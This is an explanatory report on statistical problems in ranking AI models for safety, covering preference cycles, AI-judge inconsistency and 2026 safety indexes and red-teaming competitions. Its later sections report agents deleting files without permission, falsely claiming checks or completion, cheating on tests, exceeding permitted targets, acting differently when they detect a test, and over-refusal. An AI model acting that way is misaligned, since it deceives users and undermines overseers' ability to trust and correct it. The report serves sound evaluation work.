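Votes can therefore violate the Bradley-Terry formula without forming a cycle. If A beat C in 70% of battles, the order would still be A, B, C, but no three scores would reproduce all the results. So a statistical test that rejects the formula is not evidence of a cycle.

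### Where cycles come from

One person's preferences can form a cycle even when each choice is reasonable. Suppose model A helps with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, B helps with 5% and refuses 15%, and C helps with 8% and refuses 5%. A reviewer prefers the model that helps with fewer harmful requests, unless the difference is less than five percentage points, in which case they prefer the model that refuses fewer harmless ones. The reviewer therefore prefers B to A and C to B, since each pair differs by only three points on harmful requests, but prefers A to C, which differ by six. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that individuals make intransitive choices.

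A group can produce a cycle even if all its members are consistent, as Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if people's preferences are random, any three answers have a fixed minimum chance of forming such a cycle, so at least one cycle is almost certain when there are enough answers. Real preferences are far from random because nearly everybody prefers a strong model to a very weak one. Cycles should therefore be rarer in practice and occur mostly among similar models.

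Mixing different kinds of prompts can produce a cycle in the same way as mixing different groups of voters. Even a single voter with fixed standards can produce one if different models do best on different subjects.

Finally, cycles can arise when an organiser combines several qualities by counting how many favour each model. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in test results on 57 MMLU subjects. It took three measures at a time from a set of six, including accuracy, running time and output length, and compared each pair of models by which one did better on most of the three. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. The search covered every possible set of three, which made finding a cycle likely, and speed and accuracy are unusually different qualities. But a safety organiser who counted wins on harmful answers, needless refusals and factual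 errors could also get cycles.

A leaderboard organiser can avoid cycles by combining the qualities into one score per model, as Libra-Leaderboard does with safety and capability, because scores can always be put in order. The organiser then has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and a different decision can change the order.

### Three hazards and no safest model

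Suppose a safety arena sends its voters medical, cyber and privacy prompts, and that the safer answer always wins:

| Prompts | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | A | B | C |
| Cyber | B | C | A |
| Privacy | C | A | B |

If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A wins two thirds of its battles with B, because it wins on medical and privacy prompts. B also wins two thirds of its battles with C, and C wins two thirds of its battles with A. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives all three models the same score.

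The next table shows the effect of changing the shares while keeping the models the same. It assumes unlimited votes and an equal number of battles for each pair.

| Medical, cyber and privacy shares | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Result on the arena scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 67% | 67% | 67% | Three-way tie |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 75% | 75% | 50% | A leads B by 60 points, B leads C by 60 |
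| 60%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% | A leads B by 100 points, B leads C by 100 |

If half the prompts were about cybersecurity instead, B would come first, and if half were about privacy, C would. The mix of prompts determines the ranking, whether a model's supporters choose that mix deliberately or it is accidental.

In the last row of the table, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the votes contain no cycle and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But the order A, B, C is the medical order, and A is still the least safe model on every cyber prompt. Consistent votes can therefore have the same problem as cyclic ones, and it is harder to notice because nothing in the overall results looks wrong. Only separate results for each hazard would reveal it.

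The tie in the first row is also the strongest cycle that any mixture of consistent orders can produce. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true in a consistent order, so the three win rates can't average more than two thirds. A higher average would mean that some individual voters or judges were inconsistent on the same prompt.

### Cycles in AI judges' comparisons

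Such individual inconsistency is easier to look for in AI judges than in people, because an AI judge can compare all the answers to the same prompt and repeat each comparison. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers from several sets of three models. They had each judge compare every pair of answers twice in each order, then averaged the results.

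When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models, its preferences broke transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts. The rate was highest when the models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, whichever models it compared. Flipping a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were not much more consistent than chance. One reason was that it often favoured an answer because of its position, which affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where position did not affect its choices.

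*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that a smaller judge, Meta's Llama 3 8B, gave intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases, a rate between those of the other judges.

These cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts. Among 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. However, the odds of A beating C still didn't exactly equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. Multiplying those odds gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but its actual rate was 72%.

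Small departures like this matter a lot for tests that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. An arena already does something similar, which is an advantage.

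Attempts to make the judges more consistent had mixed results. A checklist of what to look for slightly reduced cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step weakened its position bias but increased the number of cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both. A procedure that looks more careful therefore doesn't necessarily give more consistent judgements. These experiments used general prompts, so the rates may be different for safety.

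### Tests on human votes

Human votes on Chatbot Arena don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on the widely used set of 57,477 votes. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Xing then separated the results into a part that one score per model could reproduce and a part made up of cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

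The second part came to 4.2% of the total. In simulations where the formula was exactly true, the share averaged 2.5% by chance alone and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is therefore probably real, but small. No set of three models stood out as a cycle, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins.

Xing's explanation is that voters have limited attention. An even split, like a tie on HUMAINE's safety question, may mean that voters missed a serious flaw. The formula treats the split as a small difference in quality, so it can produce a wrong ranking even if most voters pick the better model in every pair. In one of his examples, A is better than B, and B is better than C. A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time because the flaw that separates C from B is easy to see. The formula ranks B first because B has the highest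 average win rate.

However, Xing notes that combining votes from different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern, as in the three-hazard example, so the Arena test doesn't establish that attention is the cause.

A much larger test suggests a different cause. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* used a log of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to check whether odds multiply. The odds multiplied for models from different companies, but votes between related models were more lopsided than multiplying the odds would predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

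| Relationship between the two models | How far actual votes exceeded the predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 37% |
| Sizes within one generation | 26% |
| Other models from the same company | 12% |

The gap is the difference in strength between two models, not a difference in percentage points. Increasing the gap by 37% raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%.

The likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. If limited attention were the main problem, votes on these hard-to-distinguish pairs should have been closer to even, but they were further from even. The effect also remained when the study allowed each model a separate strength on each of 20 topics, so broad differences in prompts don't explain it.

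A developer that wants to know whether its new version is safer than the old one should therefore compare the two directly instead of subtracting their published scores. In the study's simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

Older and smaller samples contain apparent cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting rules to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly matched the Elo order, but a method based on maximal lotteries found a cycle in the lower half of the table. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found no complete order among the early Arena models it selected, although GPT-4 beat all the others. Some of these cycles may be due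 to chance, since the 33,000 conversations in the 2023 paper average only about 170 for each of the 190 pairs of models, before removing ties.

### What a test of safety votes would take

In all of these human tests, people voted for the better answer. The results may not carry over to safety, where voters declare more ties and models may differ more from one hazard to the next.

Datasets of paired safety labels don't by themselves show whether safety comparisons form a consistent order. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons from 2022 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from Peking University, record which of two answers raters considered less harmful. A cycle needs at least three answers, so a prompt with only two can't produce one.

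Agreement rates also don't show whether the labels form a consistent order. In Condorcet's example, two voters picked at random agree on 56% of comparisons, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. If voters instead choose independently on each comparison, and 60% favour A over B, 60% B over C and 60% A over C, two of them agree only 52% of the time, but the majority order is consistent.

Failing to find a cycle doesn't establish that the order is consistent either, as Toyoda points out. Most tests assume consistency and reject it only if the votes provide enough evidence against it, so a small sample passes easily. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, and requires the votes to rule this out.

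For three models with the same observed win rate in each battle of higher against lower, the formula for the test gives these minimum numbers of votes:

| Observed win rate of the higher model | Votes needed for each pair |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 105 |
| 55% | About 420 |
| 52% | About 2,600 |

With more than three models, every set of three has to pass, so the closest contests decide the result.

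HUMAINE collects votes on trust, ethics and safety, so its data would be the natural place to start checking for a consistent order. Its first 28 models formed 378 pairs. If the roughly 24,000 comparisons were spread evenly, each pair had about 63, of which only 22 were decisive on the safety question. With 22 votes per pair, win rates would have to be about 72% to pass Toyoda's test, which is implausibly high for good models when most people see no difference between them.

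A study of five models would be more practical, since it has only ten pairs. At a 65% tie rate, collecting 420 decisive votes per pair would take about 12,000 comparisons, half as many as HUMAINE collected. The organiser should also use the same prompts for every pair and report each hazard separately. Otherwise, differences between the prompts could cause a cycle, and a consistent order could just reflect the most common hazard. Toyoda's method would suit such a study because it needs the same number of votes for every pair. It doesn't yet cover arenas, where some pairs are compared often and others rarely.

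### When a wrong formula still gives the right order

People usually defend Bradley-Terry scores by arguing that a formula can be slightly wrong and still rank models well. Good evidence supports this for general votes. When *Similar Models, Broken Odds* corrected for related models, the average score moved by 2.2 points and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, for which the formula already worked.

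Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They rejected the Bradley-Terry formula for all eight datasets they tested, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million Arena battles. They then measured how well several rating systems predicted the next result, using an average penalty for which lower is better and always predicting an even contest would give 0.693. On the Arena data, Elo scored 0.6607, a system that gives each model several numbers, and so allows cycles, scored 0.6611, and one that uses each pair's own past record scored 0.6619.

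The simpler system predicted better because it has fewer numbers to estimate. It needs only one strength score for each of Arena's 129 models, but those models form 8,256 pairs, many of which have few battles. More flexible systems did better on Hearthstone, a card game with only 27 types of deck and plenty of games between each pair. A safety arena would have few votes per pair, so simple scores would probably predict better there too, even if they were somewhat wrong.

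But good predictions don't guarantee the right order. Tang and colleagues proved that the scores recover the true order if the results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, every pair is equally likely to meet, and the number of battles is unlimited. If only the weak condition holds, the order can be wrong, as in the earlier example where A beats both of its opponents but B ranks first. Uneven pairing can also produce a wrong order, although Chatbot Arena's vote weighting was designed to correct for that.

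The defence is therefore much stronger for general quality than for safety. A model's average win rate is a sensible summary of its strength if it is better at most things. But when a model is the safest on medicine and the least safe on cybersecurity, the formula can predict its average results perfectly and still give a hospital and a software company the same score, even though they need different advice.

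### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest alternative is to publish a separate score for each hazard. In the three-hazard example, A would rank safest on medical prompts and least safe on cyber prompts, and changing the prompt mix would no longer affect the result. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a more detailed version, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which estimates a ranking for each prompt.

The main drawback of scoring each hazard separately is the number of votes it requires. At a 65% tie rate, an interval of about ±20 points takes about 3,400 comparisons per model, so ten hazards would take about 34,000. The estimates could draw on data from related hazards, but then a model's good record on phishing would partly hide a bad one on malware. Separate scores also don't resolve disagreement between voters, and readers who want one winner would have to decide for themselves how to weight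 the hazards.

Other methods keep one list but let it contain cycles or ties. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compares five rules, one of which looks for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. With equal shares of the three hazards, the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each contradict exactly one result, so they tie under this rule. An accurate leaderboard would list all three models as tied and add that they form a cycle. That would at least distinguish them from three identical models, which the Bradley-Terry scores can't do.

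Rules based on head-to-head results need enough votes for every pair. Arena's 427 text models form about 91,000 pairs, so 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair. That is barely enough to confirm an order when every model wins 60% of its battles against the model ranked just below it, and the top models are much more closely matched than that.

Giving each model several numbers needs less data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a method of this kind for training chatbots. To test it, the researchers built a dataset of cycles from answers that scored differently on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. The test shows that the method can represent cycles when they are common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that flexible methods improved predictions of real Arena votes by at most about 0.02%, and made them worse for pairs that weren't in the training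 data. A leaderboard would also need a rule to turn each model's several numbers into one rank.

It may be possible to estimate the unknown orders behind a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models, whose choices can look incoherent because they sometimes follow one consistent order and sometimes another. An organiser could try the same on an AI safety judge that weighs harm more heavily on some occasions than others. The method would find the competing orders, but someone would still have to choose which one the ranking should follow.

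Extra copies of a prompt don't affect the game-based ratings of Liu and colleagues. These ratings can also handle cycles, because the players may spread their choices over several models. But the calculation needs results for every pair of models on every prompt, and the researchers collected eight judgements for each, or about 544,000 for 17 models and 500 prompts. An AI judge can supply that many, but arena visitors mostly bring their own prompts and vote on each one once.

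A game can also have many equilibria, so the organiser has to choose between them. In the same data, one type of equilibrium put a single model first, while another produced a three-way tie. The organiser couldn't decide which type to publish from the votes alone.

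## Safety rankings without votes: Arena's indexes of late 2026

Arena began ranking models on safety in late 2026, and it did not use votes. Its Alignment Index counts misbehaviour in records of real work, and its agent safety board counts how often models carry out dangerous requests. Counting suits safety because serious failures are rare, so voters seldom see one. But an organiser has to define each failure and find a judge that can recognise it, and mistakes in either step can distort the ranking.

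### Failures in real work

Arena introduced its evaluation of agents in June 2026, saying it wanted one "that scales along with usage and capability". In its Agent Mode, people give a model a job with many steps, such as repairing a program or researching a topic. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code. Agents used at least one tool in three quarters of the sessions. In 41%, they ran commands on a computer, so they could do damage that a chatbot can't.

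The Alignment Index followed on October 8. It compares how often 27 models took unauthorised actions, credited the wrong sources or falsely claimed to have finished a task, across about 90,000 of these sessions. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that newer generations do better than older ones. Even so, leading models deleted files without permission and falsely claimed to have performed checks.

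Votes would probably miss an agent's false claims, because a user who reads that all the tests passed may believe it and thank the agent. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) does use such reactions to measure ability, combining users' praise and complaints with task completion, response to steering and reliability in running commands. A false report of success could therefore earn a model praise that counts in the index. A judge with the full record, however, can compare the agent's claims with its actions.

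The two indexes seem to measure different things. On November 22, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting ranked second for coding, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 13th, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. Several models above GPT-6.1 Sol are newer than the Alignment Index, which partly explains its low rank. But it also trailed Opus 5.5 by 139 points, although both did well on alignment.

AI judges probably do most of the labelling, since one person reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would need more than seven years of full-time work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how this kind of labelling can work. Its researchers read individual sessions and chose two problems to measure: agents that overstated how complete or well-tested their work was, and agents that weakened human oversight of it. They wrote rules for each problem, and an AI judge used them to record whether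 the problem occurred in each transcript.

The Alignment Index covers 27 models, with an average of about 3,300 sessions each. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its sessions, its measured rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a model that misbehaves in 7%. But if models delete files without permission in one session in 1,000, there would be only about three cases per model on average. Two models with the same true rate could easily differ by chance, with one case for the first and six for the second.

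### Dangerous requests in a sandbox

On December 3, Arena published its first agent safety board, which ranks 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) summarises the announcement in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*. From 180,000 real conversations between users and AI, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox, a sealed test environment with no internet connection or real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether it had helped.

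The models helped in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest failure rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%.

These differences are much clearer than those between the top models in an arena. Even if the five runs of each request counted as only one observation, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points for Inkling 2 Small and 2 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap between first and second place is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

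When each request was run five times, models helped at least once with 28.8% of the requests on average, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash had been equally likely to help with every request, its figure would have been about 95% (1 − 0.558⁵). It must therefore have helped with some requests nearly every time and refused others nearly every time. A developer could use a list of the requests it nearly always helped with to improve the model, and an arena score wouldn't provide that list.

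The records also show that when a model's first response was to use a tool, it went on to help in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it began with text. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused after it had already taken an action. A voter who saw only the final message would count these as ordinary refusals. The action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but an agent with a real email account could have sent an email.

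A low failure rate can reflect weakness as well as caution, because a model that can't write a working attack can't give much help with one. Inkling-Small, which appears to be an older relative of the safest model, ranked 68th of 69 on Arena's Coding Index. Weakness is a less likely explanation for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked 24th. Arena could separate the two causes by also giving the models harmless tasks of the same difficulty.

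Arena calls the board a preview. It omits closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way. No human user responded to the models during the test. A real criminal would probably rephrase a refused request instead of repeating it, so the failure rates may understate the danger.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose 1% of an arena's prompts are harmful, and two models independently fail on 1% and 5% of those. In a million random battles between them, 10,000 prompts are harmful. The first model alone fails on 95 of these and the second alone on 495, so voters see one model fail and the other not in only 590 of the million battles.

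If voters always voted against a model when it alone failed, and otherwise split evenly, the safer model would get about 500,200 of a million votes, a lead of about 0.14 points on the arena scale. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 500 votes, so even a million battles couldn't reliably show which model was safer.

An organiser can instead send 10,000 harmful prompts to each model and count the failures. This takes 20,000 answers, compared with two million for the battles.

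| Expected result | Failure rates of 1% and 5% | Failure rates of 0.001% and 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| A million battles, 1% of them on harmful prompts | 590 with exactly one failure | 0.6 with exactly one failure |
| 10,000 harmful prompts to each model | 100 and 500 failures | 0.1 and 0.5 failures |
| 10 million harmful prompts to each model | 100,000 and 500,000 failures | 100 and 500 failures |

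Most of the improvement comes from choosing the prompts. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from the 180,000 conversations, or 0.4%. The true share may be higher if Arena left some out, but most of the conversations would still have been useless for this test. An arena that sent voters only harmful prompts would also avoid wasting battles, but it would still depend on voters noticing the failure and caring about it.

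Counting failures is also unreliable when they are extremely rare. If a model never fails in 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. Both models in the last column would usually pass all 10,000 tests. To measure the rate of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts, an organiser needs either millions of tests or prompts that provoke the failure more often.

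A failure rate also avoids some of the problems with arena scores. It shows whether all models are becoming more dangerous, adding models to the ranking can't change it, and it can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Refusing the right requests

A model that refused everything would have a perfect record on Arena's safety board. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1 that addresses this by also testing harmless requests of the same general kind (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

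The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether a model still refuses when people try common ways around its refusals. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms covered are serious.

The order of two models can depend on how much weight an index gives to refusing harmful requests and how much to answering harmless ones. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 95%. X ranks higher only if the index gives enough extra weight to refusing harmful requests.

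| Weight on refusing harmful requests | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| Two thirds | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Four fifths | 93.2 | 91.0 |

A hospital whose chatbot discusses overdoses with worried parents may need Y, while a company that lets anonymous visitors use its agent may prefer X. Both could choose more easily using the two shares than using the combined score.

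Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preferences, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This narrower scope avoids much of the disagreement that DICES found among raters, but it also leaves out many of the questions on which people disagreed.

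The company also tests closed and open-weight models differently. It reaches closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests or answers. The open-weight results fairly reflect what a determined attacker faces, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but they are less useful to a business that plans to run the model with good classifiers.

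### A crowd of attackers

A safety ranking can still use a crowd. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, draws on public competitions in which people try to make anonymous models break their rules. Gray Swan counts how many attempts succeed. It has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Trying to break models suits a crowd better than voting on safety, because one inventive person can expose a weakness that thousands of ordinary visitors would never encounter.

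In the competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate among 24 models. The highest was 11.4%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and a model may resist every version of the same idea, but a rate per attempt can still make a model seem safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

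Such counts can be precise. On an older Gray Swan ranking, the 2025 *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 1,636 of 112,513 chats, or 1.45%. The ordinary version came second at 1.61%. If the chats were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about twice in 1,000 comparisons of equally safe models. But a handful of skilled people may have produced many of the failures, which would make the gap less certain.

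Competitions are also harder to rig than votes in one respect. A false vote looks like a sincere one, but a participant can't claim that an attack worked unless the conversation shows it. Someone could still help a favourite model by flooding it with attacks that won't work, since these add to the number of attempts but not to the model's failures. Adding 10,000 such chats to the leader's record would lower its failure rate from 1.45% to 1.34%. Keeping the models anonymous makes this harder, and running the same set of attacks on every model prevents it.

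Gray Swan writes the tests for the tracker's 17 benchmarks itself, using the competitions as a source of attacks, and runs new releases on them. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer that hosts its own model can still see the prompts as they arrive, just as it can on an arena.

### When the judge is wrong

AI judges make these large counts affordable, but even a small error rate can distort the results a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. A model that fails 1% of the time gets a measured rate of 1.9%, and one that fails 5% of the time gets 5.5%. The order is still right, but the second model appears about three times as likely to fail as the first, when it is actually five times as likely.

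With true rates of 0.001% and 0.005%, the measured rates would be about 1.001% and 1.004%. Nearly every flagged run would be a false alarm. Ten million tests would produce enough real failures to compare the models, but the judge's mistakes would obscure the difference.

People can check the flagged runs to remove false alarms. NIST, the American standards institute, did this when it used an AI tool to look for agents that had cheated on its tests. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warned that the tool could have missed others.

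A ranking can reverse if the judge misses a larger share of one model's failures than another's. Suppose model A fails in 5% of runs and model B in 3%, but A's false claims are so carefully worded that the judge catches only 40% of its failures, compared with 90% of B's. After people remove the false alarms, A has a measured failure rate of 2% and B has 2.7%, so the more dangerous model ranks as safer. An organiser can check for this by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs. In 300 unflagged runs from A, they should find about nine failures.

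AI judges can also favour their own responses. In September 2026, Arena reported that they do so 70% more often than people do. That study concerned preferences, and a judge that follows strict rules about deleted files may favour itself less. Even so, it would be risky to let GPT-6.1 Sol decide whether it had misled its own user. AI judges also tend to rate refusals more favourably than human voters do, which could hide over-refusal.

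Because of these problems, a safety ranking should publish its judge's error rates, for each model if possible, alongside the failure rates. Voters still aren't better judges of agents, because they usually don't see the commands that an agent ran.

### Choosing what to count

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on which behaviour is tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the hardest models for expert attackers to get harmful information from. But the nonprofit evaluator METR said it cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Several users also reported that it deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. A ranking based only on responses to harmful requests would have missed both the cheating and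 the reported deletions.

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores differed significantly between subjects as well as between models. Results on Arena's safety board also differ by subject. The models on the board helped with 18.9% of scam requests but 11.6% of requests for cyberattacks.

Combining behaviours in one index also requires weights. Deleting a database is much worse than misattributing a quotation, but misattributions could be far more common and dominate a simple count. Arena decides how to weight them and sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so it has a particular reason to publish the separate rates. Prolific's *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations* shows one way to do this. It sorts its 37 behaviours into six categories and lists each model's weak spot next to its score.

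Even a well-chosen list leaves gaps. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its safety test covers only listed hazards and uses artificial single prompts instead of long conversations with real malicious or vulnerable users. It says a good grade is a sign of low risk compared with available models, not proof that a model is free of risk.

### Models that notice the test

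Safety testing also depends on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. Agents sometimes write during a task that the people or accounts in it seem simulated. If two models both fail in 5% of real sessions, but one detects nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, it would score 0.5% while the other, which detects none, would score 5%.

The error could also go the other way. A model that detects it is in a sandbox may carry out a dangerous request because it infers that nobody can get hurt. Its failure rate would then overstate the danger in normal use, although it would be unwise to rely on a model whose safety depends on correctly identifying its situation.

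Arena's safety board uses requests from real people, which are more natural than invented ones, but a model might still notice that its computer has no internet connection and suspect a test. The Alignment Index uses sessions in which people wanted real work done, so a model has far fewer signs of a test to notice. But ordinary work contains few situations in which an agent could do serious harm.

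OpenAI's figures show how much a deliberately difficult test can change the rate. For *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tested whether models that faced a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in half of its ordinary sessions. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised this kind of test, and its 0% rate is consistent with either explanation.

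An organiser can use evidence from both staged tests and real sessions. If a model does well in staged tests but badly in real sessions of similar difficulty, one possible reason is that it recognised that it was being tested, and people can look for signs of this in the records.

### Do the rankings agree?

The results that these organisations highlight overlap little so far. Arena's safety board covers only open-weight models, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the leaders on Arena's Alignment Index, are closed. But Grok 4.7 scores highly on the Alignment Index and ranks third, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security ranking from a company that sells security products.

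If two rankings share only one model, there is almost no evidence of whether they agree. With three shared models, two unrelated rankings would still produce the same order one time in six. With six, they would match by chance only one time in 720, so a match would be real evidence that the rankings are related.

Gray Swan's results allow a small comparison between hazards, because the company ran the same models on several tests. These are three of the models it tested in November 2026:

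| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and the last shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated. The models rank in the same order in all three columns, which suggests that some models may be safer across quite different hazards. But the size of the gap varies. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse and ten times as high for cheating.

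The same pattern may not hold everywhere, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted misuse well but still cheated often. Rankings of different behaviours can disagree and both be correct. If Arena tests closed models on its safety board as planned, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 could have results on both of its boards. Readers could then begin to see whether agents that stay within their instructions also refuse the most dangerous instructions.
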